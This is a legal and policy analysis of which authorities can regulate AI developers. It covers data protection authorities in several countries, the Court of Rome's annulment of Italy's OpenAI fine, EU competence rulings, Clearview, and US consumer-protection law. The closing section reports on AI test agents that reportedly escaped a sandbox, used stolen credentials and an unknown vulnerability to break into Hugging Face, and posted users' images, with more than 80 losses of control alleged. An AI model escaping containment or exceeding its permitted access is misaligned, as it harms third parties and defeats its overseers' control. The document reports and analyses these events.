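The Dutch privacy authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), became the country's coordinating supervisor of algorithms in January 2023. This followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. The AP had already investigated and fined the tax administration, and many harmful algorithms use personal data, so it was an obvious candidate for the new role of "algorithm watchdog".

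The new role came with a budget of €1 million in the first year, due to rise to €3.6 million by 2026, but no new power to issue orders or fines. A separate department at the AP identifies risks that affect multiple sectors, brings the other regulators together and publishes regular reports on AI in the Netherlands.

This lets the AP speak about harms that privacy law does not cover. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it tested four chatbots as voting aids and found that in 56% of cases they put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views. It warned people not to use chatbots for this and called on the providers to stop them from giving such advice, but it could not order the providers to do so. A skewed recommendation need not misuse anyone's data, so under the GDPR the AP might have had nothing to investigate.

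The EU AI Act may give the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, firmer powers. In November 2024 the AP and the Dutch digital infrastructure regulator, the RDI, advised the government to let the AP supervise most high-risk uses that have no established product regulator, and to have the two regulators coordinate supervision of the rest. This requires a Dutch implementing law, which the government was still working on in 2026.

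### South Korea

South Korea separates privacy enforcement from AI regulation. Its Personal Information Protection Commission is independent and has its own investigators. In March 2024, the commission published the results of checks on six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It recommended that they remove identification numbers from training data and tell users when employees review their conversations.

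The commission's best-known AI case concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The commission sent DeepSeek questions that month, and DeepSeek followed the commission's advice to withdraw the app from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who had already installed the app could still use it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included what users typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The commission told DeepSeek to have the affiliate delete what users had typed and to publish a proper privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to the stores on 28 April.

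The commission acted quickly, taking about three months from its first question to a remedy. It examined where the data went but had no mandate to ask whether DeepSeek's model would help someone build a weapon.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for such questions. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor for safety incidents and report to the ministry. These duties depend on the amount of computing power used, so they can apply to a model trained on no personal data. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct violations.

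South Korea gave the more relevant mandate to the ministry, but the ministry is closer to the Korean AI industry, which it also promotes, and its penalties are smaller than the privacy commission's. The ministry's fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,000), and it promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. The privacy commission can base its fines on a company's turnover.

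### Italy

Italy's Garante had a stronger claim to the AI role than most data protection authorities. Besides issuing its 2023 ChatGPT order, it blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025, two days after sending the company questions. It also fined OpenAI €15 million, though a court in Rome later annulled the fine. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to parliament and the government to ask for the role. He argued that AI and data protection are closely connected, and that the Garante already had the expertise and independence that the EU AI Act requires.

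Italy's government preferred two agencies under the prime minister's authority. Law 132 of September 2025 makes the national cybersecurity agency (ACN) responsible for supervising AI, including inspections and sanctions. The digital agency (AgID) promotes AI and handles the bodies that certify it, while financial regulators remain responsible for their own field. The Garante, the data protection authority, keeps its powers over personal data, so it can still block a chatbot on privacy grounds.

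One argument for this arrangement is that if the main worry is AI systems attacking networks or being attacked, a cybersecurity agency has more of the right engineers than a privacy authority. Another is that a government can more easily combine supervision with industrial policy when it directs both.

That closeness is also the main objection. In its November 2024 comments on the draft, the European Commission reminded Italy that supervisors of certain sensitive uses, such as AI in policing and border control, must be as independent as data protection authorities. The AI Act lets a country choose another body to supervise those uses only if that body meets the same conditions of independence.

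### Which reasons hold up

A regulator's independence matters most when the state itself misuses data or algorithms, because an agency that answers to the prime minister would find it harder to penalise other parts of government. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined the tax administration. In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a lawful basis for its biometric face templates or stop processing them, according to McCann FitzGerald.

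A government can still give an independent regulator's work to another body. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, reports that Brazil's technology industry fears this will happen to the ANPD. A new Ministry of Justice initiative has strengthened the industry's impression that parts of the government are competing with the ANPD to set the rules for digital platforms.

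The argument about existing staff is the weakest, at least in Brazil. The ANPD grew from 50 people in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), but 188 of the 412 were on loan from other public bodies and 171 were temporary. It had finished only 8 of the 36 sanction cases it had opened since 2020, and more than half of the 36 were against organisations that had not answered its requests. It had also not yet issued its planned rules on AI under the LGPD. The ANPD fined TikTok's parent company 153.7 million reais in August 2026, which shows that it can complete a large case, but that case was about children's data (ANPD, 2026).

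Limited technical knowledge of AI is a further problem. The ANPD is only now building an AI centre to develop infrastructure and train specialists, as Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*. The DPC is better established, but its staff must divide their time between AI and other work, including cross-border enforcement and the protection of children's data, both listed in Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026).

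The best-supported argument for giving data protection authorities responsibility for AI is that they already have experience with the same companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, Arthur Cox reports, and authorities in Brazil, South Korea and Italy all got large developers to change their conduct within weeks or months. A new regulator would need years to build such relationships. But these authorities have learned mainly about notices, consent, legal grounds for using data and where data goes. That experience would help them obtain documents from a frontier developer, but it would help much less in judging from those documents whether an agent might escape a test environment.

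| Authority | Legal basis | Trigger | Power over model developers | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: ANPD | LGPD; Bill 2338/2023 and PL 6237/2025 are pending | Personal data now; under Bill 2338/2023, also AI in activities without a sector regulator | Can suspend processing and impose fines; would gain audits and rule-making | Halted Meta's AI training on Brazilian users' data for about two months in 2024 |
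| Chile: data protection agency | New privacy law; AI bill in the Senate | Personal data; AI uses that the bill regulates | Would supervise and sanction | None yet |
| Ireland: DPC | GDPR; EU AI Act, with Irish enforcement law still to come | Personal data; certain prohibited and high-risk uses | Full GDPR powers; no general power over models under the AI Act | Supervised about 180 AI products; obtained pauses at Meta and X |
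| Netherlands: AP | GDPR; coordinating role since 2023 | Personal data for orders and fines; none for warnings | Full GDPR powers; otherwise advice and coordination | Tested chatbots' voting advice; reports on AI risks |
| South Korea: privacy commission | Personal Information Protection Act | Personal data | Can investigate, order corrections and impose fines based on turnover | Secured DeepSeek's withdrawal from app stores and changes to its data practices |
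| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | Computing power used in training; high-impact uses | Can investigate and order corrections; fines up to 30 million won | Grace period of at least a year before any fines |
| Italy: Garante | GDPR | Personal data | Full GDPR powers | Restricted ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek |
| Italy: ACN and AgID | Law 132/2025; EU AI Act | AI uses that the EU AI Act regulates | ACN inspects and sanctions; no general power over models | Named as national AI authorities in 2025 |

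## Court rulings on which authority may act in Europe

Italy's Garante is the only European privacy authority to have fined OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the case should have gone to Ireland before the Garante reached its decision.

Companies dispute an authority's competence on grounds of territory (the law does not reach what they do from abroad), timing (another authority had taken over by the date of the decision) or subject matter (the issue belongs to a different field of law). OpenAI won on timing. Meta lost on subject matter at the EU's Court of Justice in 2023, and Clearview AI lost a dispute over both territory and subject matter before a British tribunal in 2025.

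### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have revealed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). After learning of the bug from the press, the Garante opened an investigation, which soon widened. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also gave some false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

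On 30 March the Garante's president issued the emergency order that led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and to other people whose data it had collected, and give both groups a way to object. It had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It had to cite consent or legitimate interests, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. The remaining conditions covered age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, and the Garante wanted to agree the campaign's content in advance.

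OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had dealt with the first seven conditions, although it was still researching how to correct errors, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the order led to a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks.

The information campaign went less well. In May OpenAI offered a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer Mira Murati, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a planned video. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed these measures with the regulator beforehand. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the Garante thought unlikely to reach enough people.

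The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach of March 2023;
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data;
- given people inadequate information about the processing;
- provided no system for verifying users' ages;
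- failed to carry out the information campaign.

On the second point, OpenAI had told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests. But ChatGPT had launched in November 2022, and the impact assessment OpenAI submitted was first drafted in February 2023 and dated from May 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It announced the decision on 20 December 2024 (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

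OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, filing the case automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, and its reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site on digital marketing.

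### How the one-stop-shop divides the work

OpenAI's winning argument depended on the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule that gives a company one lead authority for its cross-border processing. Article 55 sets the default that each authority is competent in its own country. Article 56 gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment, and makes that authority the company's sole point of contact. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so the authority of every affected country can act against it separately.

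Under Article 60, the lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) proposed fining WhatsApp for poor transparency, other authorities objected, and in 2021 the Board required a much higher fine. The final fine was €225 million, PPC Land reports.

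Other authorities can act on their own in limited cases. Article 56 lets an authority handle a matter that affects people only in its own country, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over. Article 66 allows urgent measures in exceptional circumstances, but they apply only in the authority's own country and last at most three months. Hamburg's authority used this power in May 2021 to ban Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The Board declined to make the ban final but asked Ireland's authority to investigate.

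OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so the Garante could issue its 2023 order under its ordinary powers and did not need Article 66. OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The DPC formally recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had brought its charges, but it did not reach a decision for more than eight months.

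### Why the court annulled the fine

The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore turned to the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), in which the Board answered the French and Swedish authorities' question about when an authority's competence becomes fixed. The two authorities had suggested several moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision.

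The European Data Protection Board's opinion sets the final decision as the cutoff for moving a case to another authority. If a company creates an EU establishment before then, every pending case moves to the authority of the country where that establishment is. The first authority's work remains valid, and the new one can use its evidence. The judge treated the opinion as an authoritative guide to the GDPR, although it is not legislation.

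The Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI in January 2024 but had not reached a final decision by 15 February. The judge held that, under this rule, it should have transferred the case to Ireland at once.

The Garante argued that this applied only to violations that were still going on. It had sent Ireland the material on those and kept the ones it regarded as finished. The clearest example of a finished violation is the unreported data breach, for which OpenAI missed the 72-hour reporting deadline in March 2023, before its Irish company existed.

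The Garante based this distinction on paragraph 16 of the Board's opinion, which states that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the Board as meaning that a change of establishment is statistically more likely to coincide with a long-running breach, and found that it had not excluded finished breaches.

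The court relies heavily on one adverb, which shows that the Board did not limit its opinion to lasting breaches but does not show that it had considered finished ones. The same paragraph of the opinion explains that a change of establishment can intervene only if the infringements have gone on for some time, which fits the Garante's reading better. The court has stronger textual support elsewhere in the opinion, where the Board writes of "every pending proceeding" and makes no exception.

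The judge's practical argument is more persuasive than the one about "mainly". A court normally decides who may hear a case before it looks at what happened. If competence depended on whether a breach had ended, the court would have to examine the breach first. Authorities could also disagree about whether it had ended, and one investigation could end up split between two countries, as this one had. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish.

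The Garante also argued that the rules in force when OpenAI committed the breaches should determine which authority was competent. The judge replied that the rules had stayed the same and only the facts had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. She added that other authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland after February 2024. She found that the exceptions for local cases, urgent cases and cases that the lead authority declines did not apply.

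This settled the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. The judge did not examine the other nine, so the court never decided whether to uphold the findings on training, transparency or age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers the findings hard to contest but questions the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI was fined for a far more intrusive business. The judge had each side pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

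The reason for an annulment affects what a regulator can do next. A few days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely accepted that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or the proportionality of the fine. The Luxembourg regulator can correct this and decide again, while the Garante can do so only if a higher court rules that it was competent.

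### Whether Ireland can take over

A single judge issued the ruling at first instance, and an appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, was still possible in June 2026, according to PPC Land. No appeal appears to have been publicly reported since.

Ireland has not issued a decision to replace the Italian one either. Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the Board set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce published only preliminary views, in May 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that by March 2026 no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official at one of the other authorities had said that its decision was ready.

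*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, treats the ruling as a change in which authority handles the case. On this view, the allegations still stand, and the Irish authority will presumably deal with them in cooperation with the other authorities. The Board's opinion supports this reading, because the Board expects the new lead authority to continue the transferred case.

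Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can act on OpenAI's conduct during the launch period. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The court explained why the Garante had lost competence over the case, but not how Ireland had gained it over conduct that had already ended. If Ireland has no such competence, the ruling means that no authority can act on the launch period.

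The GDPR's wording gives this objection some support. Article 56 concerns "cross-border processing", which the regulation defines as processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. In early 2023 OpenAI had no such establishment, so its processing arguably did not fit the definition. The Irish authority could presumably still act for people in Ireland, as any authority can in its own country, but not for anyone else.

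Christakis and Monga use the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, to show how far the problem could spread. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a European subsidiary and had it recognised one month before one of them issued a fine, that authority would lose its case under the Rome court's reasoning, and so would all the others. The country hosting the subsidiary might then be unable to punish what DeepSeek had done elsewhere before the subsidiary existed.

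The hypothetical shows a real weakness, but the gap arises only if courts read Article 56 in two different ways. If the article covers conduct from before the establishment, Ireland can act. If it does not, it is hard to see why the Garante should have lost its power to act. If a court in Rome took the first view and a court in Dublin took the second, neither authority could act. This could happen because the two courts do not bind each other, and only the EU's Court of Justice can impose one answer. Christakis and Monga suggest that a national court refer the question to it.

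OpenAI would find it awkward to contest the Irish authority's competence, because it argued in Rome that only that authority was competent. This is a weak safeguard against a challenge, though, because a company's earlier arguments cannot give an authority a power it lacks in law.

The Board foresaw that companies might choose their regulator. Its opinion requires a new establishment to be real and lasting, requires the company to prove it, and tells authorities to check. This should stop DeepSeek from changing its regulator by opening a letterbox office in Dublin, but a company could still do so by opening a genuine office at a convenient moment. The Rome court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and a company with many European customers has ordinary reasons to open an office there. But ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country and the speed of recognition as a "strategic lever" for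 managing regulatory risk.

A single lead authority has advantages. A company that answers to 30 national authorities may receive contradictory orders, and a person whose complaint is pending in several countries may wait while the authorities work out who should decide. The Board adds that a lead authority is better placed to enforce its decision because the company has an establishment on its territory. These benefits depend on the lead authority taking up the case. Critics of Ireland's DPC doubt that it will do so quickly, even though it has obtained pauses in AI training from Meta and X. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC for refusing to investigate part of a complaint about Meta made on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

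If Ireland does nothing, the Garante has few options. It can ask for information under Article 61, and if Ireland fails to answer within a month, it can adopt a provisional measure for Italy without proving urgency. It can also ban a new and dangerous use of data for up to three months. It probably cannot use either power to fine OpenAI for what happened in 2023.

An authority that wants to penalise a newly arrived AI company therefore has to finish its case before the company is established in Europe. The Garante had about ten and a half months between its emergency order and Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's establishment. It spent much of that time asking questions and waiting for answers, and OpenAI did not answer the second set until 20 November 2023. Complex investigations seldom go much faster, so emergency orders like the Garante's 2023 order, which the Rome judgment did not overturn,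 are likely to remain the more useful tool in the first months after a launch.

### A competition authority that applied privacy law

The Court of Justice was more permissive in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, decided on 4 July 2023. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Facebook from combining people's Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without their voluntary consent. It reasoned that Facebook's terms conflicted with the GDPR, and that a dominant company abuses its position by imposing such terms.

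Meta, Facebook's parent company, objected that the GDPR leaves such questions to data protection authorities, with Ireland's in the lead. The dispute was over subject matter, because Meta denied that the Bundeskartellamt could interpret privacy law when acting against a dominant company in Germany. Nobody doubted that the Bundeskartellamt could act against such a company.

The EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider whether a company complies with the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the Court had no legislation on the relationship between competition and data protection authorities, and based its answer on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties.

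Under this duty, the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, the competition authority cannot contradict that ruling on the GDPR, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the position is unclear, or a data protection authority is already investigating, the competition authority must consult it. It may go ahead alone if it receives no objection, or no reply within a reasonable time.

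*Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (Sarzana, 2026) describes a €2 million fine that Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, imposed on Telepass, a motorway toll company that also offered car insurance quotes in its app. The AGCM found that Telepass had not told users it shared their data with partner insurers. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine because the AGCM had never consulted the Garante, the country's data protection authority.

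The AGCM appealed to the Court of Cassation, arguing that Italian consumer law required it to consult only sector regulators, such as those for energy, credit or insurance, and that the Garante is not one because privacy law applies to every sector. The court rejected the appeal in June 2026. It held that the duty to consult follows from the EU principle of cooperation, which the Court of Justice had applied to Meta, even if no Italian statute states that duty.

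*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* thus gave authorities more room to act, but also added a ground on which they can lose in court. The extra room could be useful in AI cases, because a competition authority that suspects a dominant developer of forcing users to hand over data for training can treat a GDPR breach as part of its evidence without waiting for the Irish data protection authority to decide. But it must still show abuse of a dominant position. The ruling gives it no authority over a small developer, or over a dominant one whose model is dangerous for reasons unrelated to competition.

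### Clearview and conduct from abroad

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million for collecting photographs of people in Britain for its face recognition database, and ordered it to delete their data. Clearview had no establishment in the UK and, by then, no British customers. It sold its service to police and security bodies in other countries, and to their contractors.

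The UK's version of the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's service met this test, because its customers used it to find out about people. But the Tribunal also held that the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments or Clearview's processing for them, and that the Commissioner therefore had no jurisdiction.

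The Upper Tribunal reversed this finding in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for matters outside the law's scope did not protect a private company merely because its customers were foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing information about people for possible later use, even if no employee looks at it. Clearview's own processing could therefore count as monitoring, as well as its customers' searches.

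Like the Court of Rome, the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide that. Clearview could seek permission to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal.

The point about monitoring would not matter for most AI developers, because British privacy law already covers a company that offers a chatbot to people in Britain. The ruling matters more for a developer that has no British users but still collects data about people there. A service built to identify or profile individuals would probably count as monitoring. Whether training a general-purpose model on web pages would count is less clear, since the developer usually wants the model to learn language and facts, not to follow particular people. A model trained abroad and kept for internal use could therefore remain outside British privacy law,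 even if its training data included millions of British names.

A ruling that a regulator has jurisdiction also does not ensure that a foreign company will pay its fine. If Clearview refuses to pay, the Information Commissioner may have to ask an American court for help, as a regulator normally must when a company has no assets in its country. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary and a large European business, so a fine imposed by a competent European authority would be much easier to collect.

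## Consumer protection law applied to unsafe AI development

American consumer law applies whether or not personal data is involved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers or injures them unfairly. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In autumn 2026, federal and state officials began using these laws against conduct inside AI laboratories, where developers were testing models that no consumer had bought.

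### The tests for deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It covers most for-profit companies, except those in a few industries with their own regulators, such as banks and airlines. It covers OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business, but may not cover the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the group.

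The Act does not define deception. The FTC set out its test in a policy statement of 1983, which courts have largely followed. The agency must show that:

- the company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
- the consumers in question were behaving reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

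The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may treat established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. It therefore cannot call an experiment unfair just because the experiment was reckless.

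Neither test requires the company to have intended harm, which matters when its software does something nobody told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, argues that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may be narrower. The main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

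### Whether OpenAI misled consumers

A deception case needs a misleading statement. In his suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that it described its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, as secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. The attack on Hugging Face began in such an environment, so if OpenAI made those assurances in specific terms, they look false.

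The exact wording of a company's safety claims will matter a great deal. Courts tend to treat aspirational language, such as calling safety "core to our mission", as ordinary corporate boasting, but they can check a factual claim, such as that a test environment has no route to the internet.

Materiality is harder to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. OpenAI could argue that people subscribe to ChatGPT for help with recipes and spreadsheets, and that hardly any choose a chatbot based on how its developer isolates unreleased models. That is probably true of many subscribers.

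This argument is less convincing for businesses that connect the company's agents to their own systems, because they have a practical reason to care whether OpenAI can control an agent. The agents that posted ChatGPT users' images online also worked in OpenAI's research environment, so the security of that environment directly affected ordinary customers, whether or not they knew it existed. Internal marketing studies could show whether OpenAI thought safety claims helped sell its products.

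Even a successful deception case would have a limited effect. The natural remedy is an order to stop making the false claim, and a company could comply by publishing less about its tests while running them as before. The FTC can issue broader orders, but they must relate to the violation it has proved.

### Whether a hacked company is an injured consumer

An unfairness claim depends more on who was harmed than on what the company said. Hugging Face is a business and was not acting as OpenAI's customer, but neither fact rules out a case. A federal court in Illinois held in *FTC v. IFC Credit Corporation* (2008) that small businesses can be consumers under the FTC Act, although those businesses had signed equipment leases.

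The closer precedent is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques drawn on almost any bank account and did little to check that the account was theirs. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. A federal appeals court held that the practice was unfair, even though many of the victims had never dealt with Neovi. OpenAI's link to the harm is, if anything, more direct, because no outside fraudster came between its agents and Hugging Face.

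Still, the victims in *Neovi* were bank customers who lost money from their accounts, a familiar kind of consumer injury. Hugging Face may have spent a considerable amount investigating an intrusion and securing its systems, but a court would have to accept a technology company's costs as injury "to consumers". Hugging Face's customers are consumers of its service, which might help the FTC, but it is not obvious that the owners of a few datasets of test problems suffered much.

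The FTC would have less trouble showing that Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Hugging Face did not know about the test and had no say in it. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could not have fixed that vulnerability beforehand. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face could have stopped the agents sooner with better monitoring, but the standard is reasonable avoidance, and few companies plan for hundreds of coordinated attackers.

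OpenAI would probably rely most on the benefits of its testing, since a developer that measures how well its models hack can warn others and design safeguards before release. But the FTC could define the unfair practice as testing with inadequate containment, rather than testing itself, and compare the harm with the cost of better isolation. OpenAI's position then looks weak, because a well-isolated test would provide most of the same knowledge.

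The unfairness case over Hugging Face is therefore arguable, but a court would have to extend the precedents, and the injury so far is modest. A case about the posted images would involve OpenAI's own customers, though the FTC would still have to show that 53 unlisted postings caused substantial injury.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI incidents. The agency is examining the dangers the companies' models pose to consumers and whether the companies misled people about them. These two lines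 of inquiry correspond roughly to unfairness and deception.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence that an agency can ask a court to enforce. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. It would need the marketing materials for a deception case because they would show what the companies told customers and perhaps why.

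The FTC also planned to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Zheng says these reportedly included METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack. METR's records could be particularly useful because OpenAI gave it access that the public never had. Zheng adds that the FTC had not announced any finding of a violation or any penalty as of 25 October.

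FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wants to use existing law before writing new rules. He objects to describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own. Zheng reports him as saying that logs from some incidents supposedly beyond human control showed systems following the instructions they had received. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, summarises his position as holding the human operators accountable, not their tools.

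Ferguson is right about responsibility, although his factual point does not fit the July attack very well. OpenAI's agents had instructions to do well on a hacking test, and nobody told them to break into Hugging Face. But Section 5 does not require intent, so the FTC can hold a company responsible for poor containment without deciding whether an agent followed its instructions.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask Washington for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, which would let them agree on limits to AI development. Zheng says that Ferguson fears requirements that only a few large developers could meet. That is a reasonable worry about a licensing scheme, but it does not show that a law against misleading and injuring consumers is adequate for other dangers.

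Ferguson has argued for a narrow reading of unfairness. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson dissented because unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. He argued that the agency stretched its authority by penalising a developer merely because others could misuse a general tool. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

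His two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the reasoning in the Rytr dissent would make it hard for the FTC to act against a developer whose model could help a customer commit a serious crime, at least until a customer had done so.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California acted without waiting for the federal investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a further demand on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

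The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code allows public officers to bring proceedings to end a public nuisance. OpenAI's defences will differ between the two, because a business practice that misleads customers does not necessarily endanger the public, or vice versa.

The Unfair Competition Law is in some respects easier to use than Section 5. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone did. To prove a fraudulent practice, the Attorney General must show that it was likely to deceive members of the public. Under the "unlawful" part, the office can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, such as a computer crime statute or SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Courts disagree about what makes a practice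 "unfair".

Bonta's account of the facts depends on foreseeability. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and its test environment had flaws. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public products, then ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to present the attack as an unlucky accident during responsible research.

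OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. This supports the same argument, because a company that has seen dozens of escapes can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. The complaint also mentions an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The figure of 80 should be interpreted carefully, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as losing control. An agent that fetches a web page despite a block and an agent that breaks into a server have both exceeded their limits, but only the second has done serious harm. A court will want to know how many of the 80 cases resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

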